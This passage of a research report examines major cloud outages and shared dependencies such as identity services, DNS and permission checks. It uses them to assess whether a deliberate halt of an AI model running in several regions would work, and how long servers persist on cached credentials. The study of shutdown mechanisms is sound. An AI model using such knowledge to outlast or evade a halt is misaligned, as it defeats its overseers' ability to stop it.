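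Accounts written soon after the outage also differed about the cause. Duke's IT office blamed an internal monitoring system that disrupted communication between servers. This resembles the load balancer problem, which the DNS failure caused hours later. *DNS Failure Triggers Multi-Service AWS Disruption in US-EAST-1* (Converge Digest, 2025) used AWS's status posts to report the sequence of failures correctly on the same day. A description of only the later stages could mislead anyone trying to work out which shared service matters most.

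### The fault of November 15, 2026

Sign-in through Northern Virginia had trouble again a year later. On November 15, 2026, AWS said it was investigating connectivity problems in the region that were also affecting Identity Center sign-in and the creation of new AWS accounts. outages.live's *AWS* (2026) reproduces two status posts, from 12:39 and 12:45 UTC, neither of which gives a cause. The German web magazine Dr. Web covered the fault the same day in Seyfferth's *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* (2026), which addressed what companies with servers in Frankfurt should check.

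It is unclear from the posts whether sign-in failed only for customers whose Identity Center was in Northern Virginia, or whether people with servers in Frankfurt were locked out of them. That February, AWS (2026) announced an option to run Identity Center in several regions, but it protects only customers who choose to use it. The fault is not listed in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), which the trade publication CRN published on December 3. Until the cause and duration are explained, the incident is little more than another case in which connectivity trouble in Northern Virginia coincided with a sign-in failure.

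### Using a provider's account to judge a deliberate halt

AWS does not publish a full summary of every fault, but it commits to publishing one when a problem has a broad and significant impact on customers, for example when a significant percentage of control plane requests fail. Each summary must cover the extent of the problem, its contributing factors and what AWS did in response. In July 2026 the company listed 18 summaries going back to 2011, and 11 of them were about Northern Virginia. That is AWS's oldest region, so it has had the most time to fail. A smaller failure of a shared service might never get a summary, so the list is a poor guide to how often such services break.

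The summaries are most convincing where AWS admits a weakness, because it had little to gain by inventing the Redshift defect or by revealing that it had no procedure for the lease problem. These admissions are good evidence that the dependencies existed. The omission of a dependency is much weaker evidence that it does not exist, because an outage reveals only the dependencies it affects.

An application can be unusable while its server is healthy, so AWS's statements about running servers don't establish whether the applications on them worked. If the model in Northern Virginia had looked up each user's account in DynamoDB before answering, its users would have had no answers until the database came back, even though the model's servers never went down. The outage might have made no difference to a model doing a long calculation that did not need the database.

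AWS's engineers worked to end both outages from the start, and in October 2025 they restored console sign-in after about an hour and a half. Someone deliberately halting a workload could instead try to keep a service down for days or remove several services together. Neither summary contains evidence of how workloads would behave under those conditions. The provider's engineers would work against an outsider who tried this, but not against a provider acting on its own systems.

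AWS deliberately shut down a few functions during the outages. At 12:35 PM on December 7, 2021, while its monitoring was still impaired, it turned off message delivery in EventBridge, a service that passes notices of events between applications, to relieve the congested network. It turned delivery back on two hours later, and the service took until 6:40 PM to clear the backlog. The shutdown shows that a provider can switch off a chosen function across a region during an emergency, though turning off message delivery is very different from ending a particular customer's computation.

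Both outages also suggest that deliberately causing an outage to halt a workload would be difficult to control. In December 2021, the congestion deprived AWS's staff of the monitoring and deployment tools they needed. Anyone who disabled an internal network on purpose could likewise be unable to check whether the intended workload had stopped. The October 2025 outage was hard to reverse. Engineers restored the missing DNS information in less than three hours, but the overload that followed kept parts of EC2 impaired until the afternoon, including for customers unconnected to the original fault.

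## Outages that struck every region at once

During both AWS outages, a complete copy of the model in Oregon or Ireland could probably have kept serving users. Separate copies do not provide this protection if they all receive the same faulty record or all refuse requests once their information is out of date. Faults like these have disrupted Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Alibaba in many or all of their locations at once.

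### A blank record at Google Cloud

When a program asks Google Cloud to read a file or delete a server, software called Service Control first checks the request against the customer's usage quota and other policies. It can also refuse a request because billing is disabled or the project has been deleted. Each region runs its own Service Control with its own database, so a failure in one region should not disrupt the checks in another.

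Google manages quotas globally, however, and copies each change to all these databases almost instantly. On June 12, 2025, it copied a faulty one. Google's full report, which the booking software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives this sequence:

1. On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check and released it one region at a time. The code would run only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet, so the gradual release never tested it.
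2. At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database.
3. Within seconds, the database had copied the change to every region.
4. In each region, Service Control read the policy and ran the new code, which tried to use a value that did not exist. The program crashed, restarted and crashed again.

The new code could not handle a missing value. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. Google wrote that a flag would have exposed the problem during testing. BTW Media argues that releasing the code gradually gave little protection because the data that activated it went everywhere at once.

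Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The code had an off switch, which they had ready at about 25 minutes and had applied everywhere by 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In Iowa (us-central1), one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. The copies retried without the random delays that would have spread out the load. Google had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and the region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. AWS's expired leases caused a similar overload four months later.

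According to Google's first report, the outage ended at 1:49 PM, three hours after it began, and every region except Iowa had recovered by 12:48 PM. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's status log, shows that some products took much longer to recover. The last was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for customers on request. It recovered fully at 6:18 PM, after Google restored its capacity in Belgium and Singapore.

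The outage looked less uniform from outside than Google's account might suggest. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that identical requests to Fitbit timed out or returned errors in some places and succeeded in others. Spotify repeatedly returned a code meaning the user was not authorized. ThousandEyes concluded that some copies of Service Control had treated the blank fields as refusals, and that corrupted identity policies were the root of the problem. Google reported a crash caused by a quota policy and did not mention refusals. The measurements are good evidence of the errors users received, but ThousandEyes could only infer what was happening inside Google.

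### Whether running servers stopped

Google's first report contains the most direct evidence about virtual machines, the rented servers on which most workloads run. According to Pingoru, Google wrote, "Existing streaming and IaaS resources were not impacted." IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, covers rented servers, disks and networks, so machines already running stayed up. Google neither repeated nor withdrew the statement in its full report.

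Google listed Compute Engine, its server rental service, among the affected products. Google described the problem as errors in requests to its services and trouble using its web pages, so customers could have had difficulty creating or deleting servers while existing ones ran normally.

Two customers' accounts support this reading. Converlens (2025) reported that its application servers and databases kept running and that its engineers could still reach them. GitLab hosts software projects and runs much of its service on Google Cloud. Its *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the websites it hosts for customers went down completely because they depended on Google's storage service. GitLab's main site lost functions such as resizing images, and automated jobs were delayed, partly because GitLab had trouble adding machines to run them. The review does not report that any running machine shut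 down.

If the company had been running its model in two Google Cloud regions that morning, the servers could have continued any calculation that used only data already in memory. Many answers to users would have failed if each one required reading a file from storage. The engineers might also have been unable to delete the servers, and unlike in the AWS outages, they would have had this problem in both regions. Google called the errors intermittent, so repeated attempts might eventually have worked.

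Asking Google to shut down the model would have been difficult too. GitLab's staff could not open a support case because the web console was down, so they used Slack and email. They struggled to remember how to escalate a problem, because the handbook that explained it was on one of the failed websites. Google's public status page also depended on the affected systems and did not show the outage for about an hour. GitLab could not avoid the outage by redirecting its traffic, because all three zones it used had the same problem.

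### Sign-in services that rejected valid users

Google had an earlier worldwide outage on December 14, 2020, when its User ID Service, which holds the records used to authenticate Google accounts, began to refuse requests. According to Google's explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), the company had started moving the service to a new storage allocation system in October, but parts of the old system remained and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. After a grace period ended, automation cut the service's storage allowance, and the database could no longer record changes.

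The existing account records were still there, but most of the data the service read soon counted as outdated. For security reasons, Google had designed the service to reject requests when its data was outdated. By contrast, an AWS region cut off from permission updates keeps applying the rules it already has.

The outage lasted about 50 minutes. IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020) records Google's preliminary statement that cloud services needing authentication "would have returned an error for all users". The full report gave much lower failure rates for some services, including about 4% of requests to the control plane of Google's Kubernetes service and about 15% of requests to Cloud Storage. The storage failures affected only requests that used certain kinds of authentication. GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020)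 explains that almost all of GitLab's requests used those kinds, so its failure rate was much higher. According to BTW Media, existing network settings continued to work.

In March 2021, Microsoft mistakenly deleted a key that its customers' applications needed to recognize valid logins. When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity service issues a token, a digital pass with a cryptographic signature. Applications check the signature against a list of keys that Microsoft publishes in one global location. An automated system regularly removes old keys, and engineers had marked this one to be kept for a complicated migration between clouds. Microsoft's *Notification* attributes the deletion to a bug that made the system ignore the mark.

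From 19:00 UTC, applications picked up a new list that was missing a signing key and stopped trusting tokens signed with that key, according to Microsoft's explanation in Redmond's *Failure to Authenticate Causes Users to Lose Access to Apps*. Users lost access to Teams, Exchange, the Azure portal and other services. Microsoft restored the key information just over two hours later, iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage* reports.

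This outage resembled a halt by command because the publishing system was working and applications correctly followed the list of keys it published. Someone who deliberately removed a key could presumably lock people out of many applications in the same way, though the applications' servers would keep running and anyone whose tokens were signed with another key would keep their access.

Less information is available about Alibaba Cloud's outage of November 12, 2023. The company detected faults in its web console and API at 5:44 PM and had restored everything by 9:11 PM, according to Silicon UK's *Alibaba Cloud Outage Takes Down Shopping, Communications Apps*. The failed services included the shopping site Taobao and the workplace app DingTalk. Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Owned Apps Go Back Online After Technical Issue at Alibaba Cloud* reports that engineers restarted components in batches, restoring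 consoles in Hangzhou and Beijing first and most others by 7:20 PM.

The engineer Vonng argued that authentication was the most likely cause of the Alibaba Cloud outage. A hardware fault should affect at most one zone and a network fault at most one region, so a failure in all regions suggested a problem in a component they shared. Vonng thought billing or another global service was possible but less likely. Alibaba said most of its other cloud products were operating normally, according to w.media's *Alibaba Cloud outage sees apps taken offline* (2023). If so, existing servers probably kept running while customers had trouble managing them.

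### Networks that users could not reach

Facebook runs its own data centers rather than renting them from a cloud provider, but its outage of October 4, 2021 is the clearest example of disconnection. A faulty command cut the links between its data centers, and a bug kept an audit tool from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers were set up to stop announcing their addresses to the rest of the internet if they could not reach the data centers, which is sensible when one site has a bad connection and others can take over. This time every site had lost contact, so all the DNS servers stopped announcing their addresses.

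Facebook said its DNS servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational", according to Communications of the ACM. ThousandEyes reported that the company's apps were unavailable worldwide for more than seven hours, and took the length of the outage as a sign that something besides DNS was keeping Facebook's engineers from fixing it.

The Azure Front Door outage of October 29, 2025 also left users unable to reach applications, but in this case the machines that relay traffic crashed. Front Door directs users through more than 200 sites worldwide. Every site holds settings for a very large number of customers, and a change by one customer normally reaches every site within 5 to 10 minutes.

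Microsoft sends each change to a few sites first and checks that they are healthy before continuing. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain why this safeguard failed. A series of customer changes, processed by two versions of Microsoft's control plane, produced settings that the relay software could not handle. The software crashed only later, when it cleaned up memory after loading the new settings. By then every health check had passed, so the settings had spread worldwide and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft would have used to undo the change.

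In each relay server, a master process loads settings and manages the processes that handle traffic. When the master process crashed, all of the server's relay software went down, and reloading the settings took about four and a half hours. ThousandEyes (2025) dates the first failures to around 15:45 UTC. Service returned to normal at 00:05 UTC, according to *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, an account by Cambrionix, an affected customer. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted the Azure portal, Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

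Tiwari and colleagues add that Microsoft blocked changes to Front Door settings until November 5 while it installed new safeguards. A company that served its model through Front Door therefore could not have removed the model's route there for a week, even though users could have reached the model again for most of that time. The company would have had to delete the model's servers or find another way to block access to them.

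Front Door's relay servers stopped, but Microsoft did not report that the customers' own servers behind them had stopped too. People could probably still have used a model if they knew an address for it that bypassed Front Door.

In February 2026, a blank value also caused a failure at Cloudflare, whose network protects and relays traffic for many websites. Google's software had crashed on a blank field, which stopped requests, but an automated clean-up at Cloudflare treated the blank as an instruction to remove every network address range that customers had brought with them. Haranas reports that it withdrew about 1,100 ranges, a quarter of the total, before engineers stopped it. This cut users off, and the disruption lasted six hours.

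### Unreachable AI services

An earlier Cloudflare outage, on November 18, 2025, left many people unable to open ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. A configuration file had grown too large for the software that relays traffic to websites, and the software crashed. Many customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard, where they might have rerouted their traffic.

The fault was in the network between users and the AI companies' servers, so there is no reason to think it ended any computation on them. A model partway through a long task could have continued if it did not need Cloudflare to reach its tools.

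On February 27, 2026, a problem with a shared safety filter raised error rates for all Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform for 1 hour and 58 minutes, in US regions and at the global endpoint (Google Cloud, 2026). Google had changed the configuration of the filter, which supports every Gemini model, and certain requests then caused it to lose capacity. Engineers fixed the problem by undoing the change and adding capacity to the filter. The report does not describe a fault in the models themselves.

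Requests failed when the filter failed, so Google apparently did not let them bypass it. A service that requests cannot bypass could refuse requests to many models at once. But refusing requests would not delete copies of a model or stop a program that ran one without using the filter.

A similar fault on September 29, 2026 affected AI models in Microsoft's Sweden Central region for almost six hours. To answer a request, the Azure OpenAI Service looks up the customer's account details. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that a software update cleared the stored copies of these details at a busy time, which helped raise lookups to about 20 times their normal level. The lookup service could no longer open connections to its database, although the database was healthy. An automated health check treated the lost connections as a sign that the lookup servers were broken and kept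 restarting them.

Users received errors, which Microsoft traced to a fault in the account lookup rather than in the models. The dependency was confined to one region, and some customers had chosen a type of service that can send requests to models elsewhere. The weakness would have been more serious if every region had used the same lookup service.

### How the Microsoft 365 outage spread

*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that people around the world lost access to Microsoft 365 services such as Exchange email and the AI assistant Copilot on November 12, 2026. The failure spread between gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them to the right service, because the servers had the same software defect and took over one another's traffic. No faulty record or central check was responsible.

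Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update. Under heavy load, parts of the software had to wait for one another, which used up the server's processing power and memory. The effect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker machines. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes two conditions that exposed the defect in November: an unrelated problem had removed nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity, and Teams traffic had moved to the gateway that also served Exchange.

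When a server stopped responding, its traffic automatically moved to a healthy one, which then failed in the same way. If total traffic stays constant and a share *f* of equally sized servers is out of use, each remaining server must handle 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load. Losing 14% of capacity raises the load by about 16%, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. At the lowest point, reached within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Waiting requests immediately overwhelmed servers that came back.

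The outage lasted more than 24 hours, according to Haranas. Microsoft could not switch the defect off and had to write an update that restored the older code. Shared software and a rule for moving traffic were enough to connect servers in many places, so anyone looking only for central services would miss this kind of dependency. The outage also weakens Vonng's reasoning about Alibaba, because a failure in every region can start outside a shared authentication service.

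### How far a failed check reaches

The table compares the main effects of these outages on customers and users. A dash means the accounts of the outage do not establish the effect.

| Outage | Length | Freeze | Lockout | Disconnection | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google sign-in, December 2020 | About 50 minutes | Some requests to Kubernetes control planes failed | People could not sign in | About 15% of storage requests failed | – |
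| Microsoft signing key, March 2021 | Just over 2 hours until Microsoft restored the key | – | Applications rejected valid logins | – | – |
| Facebook, October 2021 | More than 7 hours | – | – | Nobody could reach the apps | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, November 2023 | About 3.5 hours | Customers had trouble managing resources | Console access failed | Taobao, DingTalk and other apps failed | – |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 3 hours, longer for some products | Requests to change resources failed | The console failed for some customers | Applications could not reach storage and other services | – |
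| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | More than 8 hours | Microsoft blocked changes for a week | The Azure portal was disrupted | Users could not reach applications | – |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Several hours | – | Many customers could not log in to the dashboard | Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude | – |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | About 2 hours | – | – | Some requests to Gemini models failed | – |
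| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | More than 24 hours | – | – | Users could not reach email and other services | – |

The last column is empty because none of these accounts shows that an outage shut down customers' running servers. Some servers may still have shut down, since providers rarely report on individual workloads.

Google's control plane failures had much narrower effects than its failed checks. In February 2021, a fault in its network control plane lasted just over four hours. Google Cloud (2021) reports lost network traffic for servers that customers had recently created, changed, deleted or moved, while unchanged servers had no trouble. In May 2025, typical waits to create, change or delete a server in Iowa or Northern Virginia grew from seconds to minutes, and the longest from minutes to hours, but Google Cloud (2025) says that running servers continued normally. Some discounted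 servers that Google can take back at short notice got stuck while shutting down.

The difference comes from how often a workload needs each service. Suppose a server reads its storage 100 times a minute and the company changes its settings once a day. If the control plane fails for an hour, the company will probably have no change to make and won't notice. But if every read needs a permission check that fails closed, an hour-long outage of the permission service could block 6,000 reads.

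When permission checks fail, stored results delay the effect. Losing the control plane blocks roughly those requests that try to change something, while a failure of permission checks blocks any request whose check can't be answered from a stored result. The share blocked by failed checks may be close to zero at first, but it grows as the stored results expire. GitLab saw a similar pattern in December 2020, when more of its requests succeeded early in Google's outage than later.

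A service that keeps its last good settings can avoid such a failure. On September 30, 2026, some Azure gateways, which connect customers' own networks to the cloud, restarted and could not get their settings because a control plane was overloaded. After trying for about 30 minutes, the gateways used copies stored on the machines and restored their connections, according to Microsoft. Google has promised to let requests through if a Service Control check fails. BTW Media points out that this is safer for quotas than for permissions, because Google can settle a quota with the customer afterwards.

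An identity failure can also disrupt administrative tasks for longer than it disrupts everyday work. In March 2020, errors in Google's permission service disrupted many products for three and a half hours, but outdated data continued to interfere with some administrative tasks for 14 hours, according to Google Cloud (2020). If engineers were trying to halt a model during such a failure, failed permission checks might first cut the model off from its storage and then block the engineers' command to delete its servers. If the model needed nothing more from storage, the failure would obstruct only the engineers.

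## Finding shared dependencies by measurement, testing and formal models

The company that runs its model in Oregon and Ireland would want to know before an emergency which shared services its servers cannot run without. Past outages show this only for the services that failed. Engineers and researchers have looked for such dependencies in advance by probing services over the internet, comparing lists of components, disabling systems on purpose and checking mathematical models of software.

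### What outside probes recorded

ThousandEyes sends test requests to websites and cloud services from many places and records the replies. Its *AWS Outage Analysis* (2021) reports that in December 2021, people around the world could not reach the AWS web console for more than an hour. The network paths to AWS were healthy, which indicated that the fault was inside AWS. ThousandEyes could see this about an hour before AWS acknowledged a problem on its status page.

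The results for servers are harder to interpret. At worst, 61% of test requests to EC2 in Northern Virginia succeeded. The requests seem to have gone to the EC2 service that customers use to manage their servers, and AWS says the servers kept running. ThousandEyes also reported effects on EC2 in the US, Europe and Asia-Pacific that varied with the user's internet address. Hicks (2021), in *Internet Report*, describes these as effects on users outside North America. A user in Germany whose request went to Northern Virginia would count as affected even if every server in Frankfurt was working. The measurements therefore don't show that anything stopped in Oregon or Ireland.

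ThousandEyes first put the start of the October 2025 AWS outage at about 07:55 UTC and reported no network trouble. Its *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), updated four days later, puts the start at 06:49, when data was lost at the edge of AWS's network in Virginia. The explanation of the empty DNS record came from AWS, because ThousandEyes' probes could detect timeouts but not the internal service that caused them. ThousandEyes also reports that well-designed multi-region applications failed if they relied on Northern Virginia, but it doesn't give a number.

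Another approach is to count incidents on status pages. *A Year of AWS Outages* (Schmidt, 2026) reproduces figures from the monitoring company StatusGator, which counted 12 AWS incidents in 2025 that did not belong to a single region. They lasted almost 32 hours in total, about 0.36% of the year. Northern Virginia had 10 incidents and almost 34 hours of downtime, while no other region had more than three incidents.

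If all 12 incidents had stopped the company's model, its shared services would have been down 36 times as long as the 0.01% downtime assumed in the earlier calculation. But an incident can be a freeze that leaves servers running. Schmidt writes that running in several regions gives no protection when IAM or Route 53 fails. That claim is too strong if only the control plane is down.

### How many websites share a provider

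In 2016, attackers flooded the DNS provider Dyn with traffic and made Twitter, Netflix and other sites unreachable for a few hours. Pinterest went down too, although it did not use Dyn directly. It used Fastly, a content delivery network (CDN) that keeps copies of websites' content near their users, and Fastly used Dyn.

The attack prompted *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, 2020), a study of the 100,000 most popular websites. The researchers looked up who provided each site's DNS, content delivery and security certificates, and called a dependency critical if the site would lose the service when one outside provider failed. For example, a site with a second DNS provider was not critically dependent on the first.

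The study found that 89% of the sites critically depended on at least one outside provider. Critical dependence on an outside DNS provider was less common among popular sites, at 28% of the top 100 compared with 85% of the full sample. Despite the Dyn attack, the share of sites with a critical DNS dependency rose by 4.7 percentage points between 2016 and 2020.

Indirect dependencies made some small providers important. DNSMadeEasy was directly critical to only 1% of sites, but the largest certificate authority, DigiCert, relied on it. Including DigiCert's customers raised that share to 25%.

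That figure may overstate the effect of an outage. Kashaf and colleagues counted a site as dependent on its certificate authority if visitors' browsers had to check with the authority that the certificate was still valid. Some browsers load the page anyway if the authority doesn't respond. An incorrect response can do more damage than no response. In 2016 the authority GlobalSign mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked, which blocked access to Dropbox, the Guardian and other sites. The problem lasted more than a week because browsers had stored the incorrect responses.

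Newer studies have found similar concentration. *A First Look at the Consolidation of DNS and Web Hosting Providers* (Wang, MacMillan and colleagues, 2021) found that over 75% of the top 10,000 domains relied on one organization for DNS, and that five companies hosted 62% of the sites' main pages. The group later measured from six places around the world and got figures of over 70% and 60% (*A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure*, 2025).

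Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, compared 150 countries. They argue that the combined share of the top five companies can hide large differences, so they use a score:

*S* = Σ(*aᵢ*/*C*)² − 1/*C*

Here *aᵢ* is the number of sites that use provider *i*, and *C* is the total number of sites. Squaring the shares gives large providers more weight. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, five companies host 59% of the top sites. The two largest host 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, which adds 0.179 to the score. In Hong Kong they host 33% and 12%, which adds 0.123. A failure of the largest host would therefore affect a larger share of top sites in Azerbaijan than in Hong Kong.

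None of these studies can identify the region a site depends on. When Wang's group presented its results in November 2025, an audience member asked what would happen to Amazon-hosted sites if Northern Virginia failed. The group acknowledged that it had measured only the publicly visible side of each site. Its method would identify Amazon as the host of the company's model but would not reveal whether the servers in Ireland needed anything from Virginia. The studies also measure disconnection, so they don't show whether a server would stop computing.

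### Comparing lists of components

An audit from inside the cloud can find dependencies that outside probes miss. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) presents INDaaS, a system that looks for components shared by supposedly independent copies of a service. It lists the hardware, software and network routes that each copy uses and combines the lists into a fault graph, a diagram of which failures cause which others.

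Suppose a service runs on two servers that connect through the same switch. The service fails only if both servers fail. Each server fails if its own hardware fails or the switch does:

service fails = (switch OR hardware 1) AND (switch OR hardware 2)

This simplifies to switch OR (hardware 1 AND hardware 2). The owner expected an outage to need two failures, but failure of the switch alone is enough. Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, uses the term "risk group" for a set of components that can cause an outage if they fail together. Engineers look for risk groups with only one member so they can remove them, and someone planning to halt a workload by causing an outage would look for the same groups.

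Finding every smallest risk group takes a long time in a large network. INDaaS can instead mark components as failed at random, check whether the service would fail, and record the failed components if so. It repeats this many times, perhaps 10 million, and lists the smallest sets first. In a network of 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the exact method of finding every group took about 40 hours, while the random method found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours.

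Shared dependencies are harder for customers to find when they use two cloud providers, because providers keep their component lists secret. Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that cut off a power source and its backup, making both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds there unavailable for hours. INDaaS can compare encrypted lists so that the providers learn only how many components they share and how many different components they have in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives a similarity score. For example, if cloud A uses internet provider A and power sources A and B, and cloud B uses internet provider B and the same power sources, they share two of four components, for a score of 0.5.

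Two regions can have a low score and still share a dependency that could halt both. If each had 1,000 components and they shared only an identity service, their score would be 1/1,999, or about 0.0005. They would look almost independent even if neither could work without that service. The fault graph handles this case better, but someone must still determine whether a server fails when the identity service does or keeps running on stored credentials.

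An audit also goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that INDaaS checks a system before deployment and cannot detect problems that later updates introduce. The monitoring company Datadog had such a problem in March 2023, according to *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (2026). An automatic security update deleted network routes on its machines and took 50–60% of the nodes in its Kubernetes clusters offline. This was the company's first outage across several regions, and as in the Microsoft 365 outage, shared software was enough to make them fail together.

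### Disabling systems on purpose

Netflix regularly rehearses the loss of an AWS region by moving its users to other regions, in exercises it calls Chaos Kong. It credited these exercises with limiting the effects of a DynamoDB outage in Northern Virginia in September 2015. The exercises test whether the remaining regions can carry the load. But the "lost" region is still running, so hidden calls to it still work, and the exercises may not reveal those dependencies.

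Facebook's "storm" drills go further and take a service, a data center or a whole region offline. But Facebook said after its October 2021 outage that it had never simulated the loss of the network connecting all its data centers. A realistic test of something so central could itself cause an outage.

Google used deliberate outages to find dependencies on Chubby, a service that many of its systems use to coordinate their work. The global version of Chubby was so reliable that engineers began to build services that could not work without it. In any quarter when it had not failed enough by itself, Google shut it down briefly, which exposed these dependencies soon after engineers added them. This is close to the experiment that someone planning a halt would want. However, Google designed the outages to stay within the downtime it had told its engineers to expect, so they would not show what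 happens if an outage lasted a day or a week.

The October 2025 outage also revealed problems that a drill might have found. Akamai, which competes with AWS, reports that customers' instructions for switching to backups assumed access to AWS control interfaces that were down. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, diverted scheduled emails, reports and other background tasks to a backup queue. But a defect in replaying the queue delayed those tasks after AWS had recovered, according to *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026). A drill could have found that defect only if it included the recovery.

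The company can run a smaller test by itself, without harming other customers. It could block a few of its servers in Ireland from contacting an identity service and record what stops working. The test would cover the connections its servers make, but not those AWS's services make on their behalf.

### Reconstructing the DNS race

A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system, tries every possible order of its steps, and reports any order that breaks a stated rule. Within weeks of the October 2025 outage, two people outside AWS used model checkers to reproduce the race between the updaters that emptied DynamoDB's DNS record.

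In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled one planner and two updaters, using AWS's summary of the outage and a few assumptions. The first rule to be checked was that DNS must keep working after an updater has applied a newer plan. Younas used the model checker Spin and found that the sequence AWS had described could break this rule. The slower updater replaced plan 4 with the older plan 3, and the faster updater's clean-up then deleted plan 3.

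Younas then reread AWS's summary and tried a more direct rule, that no updater may delete the active plan. This rule produced essentially the same result. The race disappeared when each updater had to finish the critical steps without interruption.

That detail determined whether a second model, written in the specification language TLA+, showed the race. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) says its author had ChatGPT translate Younas's model. The translation treated each updater's work as a single uninterrupted step, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Anyone who had modeled the system before the outage with the same simplification would have concluded that it was safe.

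The day before Younas published, Helwer (2025) doubted on a TLA+ mailing list (*Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*) that anyone outside Amazon had enough detail to model the bug. The two reconstructions show that the published sequence is possible, but they can't confirm that AWS's code works as modeled. Amazon had the details and already used TLA+ for DynamoDB. In the same discussion, Felipe replied that this didn't mean Amazon had checked everything, and suggested that nobody had expected trouble from updating DNS records this way.

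Both models also end at the DNS record. They don't include the expired leases that kept EC2 from recovering for another 11 hours, or any customer's workload. To predict whether the company's model would stop, someone would have to add the company's servers, their stored credentials and everything the servers do when a request fails.

### Finding the Redshift defect in advance

The Redshift defect from October 2025 is a useful test of these methods, because it made queries in every region depend on an IAM interface in Northern Virginia. An outside probe could have run a query in Ireland every minute for years and found nothing wrong until that interface failed. An audit could have found the dependency if AWS's lists included the call to Virginia, and a formal model would have needed the same information. Blocking the company's own servers from Virginia would not have revealed the dependency,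 because the call came from Redshift.

The most promising test would have been to cut a region off from Northern Virginia and run ordinary queries there. AWS could do this in a region without customers, but the result would apply to real workloads only if the test used the same software and kinds of credentials as they do. A test that used only logins defined inside Redshift would have missed the defect, because the outage did not affect those logins.

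Engineers usually look for hidden dependencies so they can remove them. If the company found that both copies of its model needed the same service, it would normally add a fallback, and losing that service would no longer stop the model. Anyone who wanted to use the dependency to stop the model in an emergency would have to leave it in place and retest it after every relevant update.

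## How long running machines last without identity, DNS or metadata

If an identity service fails, a running server can keep using its stored credentials until they expire. Stored DNS answers and metadata have time limits too. Providers publish many of these limits, so one can estimate when losing a shared service would begin to affect the model in Oregon and Ireland.

### Published time limits

The owner of a DNS name sets how long other computers may reuse an answer before asking again. In October 2025, stored answers gave little protection to programs opening new connections to DynamoDB, and AWS said these answers delayed some customers' recovery by up to 15 minutes. A program with an open connection doesn't need to look up the address again until that connection closes.

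The 60-second limit on Google's stored metadata checks is shorter still, though services can extend it if the checker returns errors.

Credentials usually last for hours. When a company lets a server use other AWS services, IAM sets the permissions, a metadata service on the server supplies temporary credentials, and the company's software uses them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. These credentials last six hours, according to Saito's *Avoid extending IMDS credentials expiry unconditionally*, a change to AWS's software. In *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, AWS promises new ones at least five minutes before the old ones expire. If the supply stops, a server might have anywhere from a few minutes to almost six hours left, depending on when it last received credentials.

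Other programs use AWS credentials with different limits. A program that takes on a role, which is a set of permissions, gets credentials that last one hour by default and 15 minutes at minimum, according to AWS. According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, the role's owner can set the maximum between 1 and 12 hours. An IAM user can request credentials that last up to 36 hours. Long-term access keys have no built-in expiry, and AWS says they would work indefinitely in a region that had lost contact with the others.

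A region cut off from Northern Virginia can also keep issuing temporary credentials for at least 24 hours. Credentials that a server received at the end of that period would last another six hours, assuming AWS issues server credentials in the same way. After a network break between Ireland and Northern Virginia, the model's servers could therefore keep renewing their credentials for at least 24 hours and would have valid ones for at least 30. If Ireland's own identity service failed, the first credentials could expire within minutes.

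Microsoft's Entra issues access tokens, which programs present with each request. Microsoft gives each token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, averaging 75, so that programs do not all ask for new ones at the same time. Some programs get tokens that last 20 to 28 hours. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also gives a maximum of 28 hours.

Azure servers often use a managed identity, which Azure creates and maintains so the company has no password to look after. Microsoft stores the tokens for these identities for around 24 hours.

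| Stored item | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| DynamoDB's DNS answers, October 2025 | Up to about 15 minutes |
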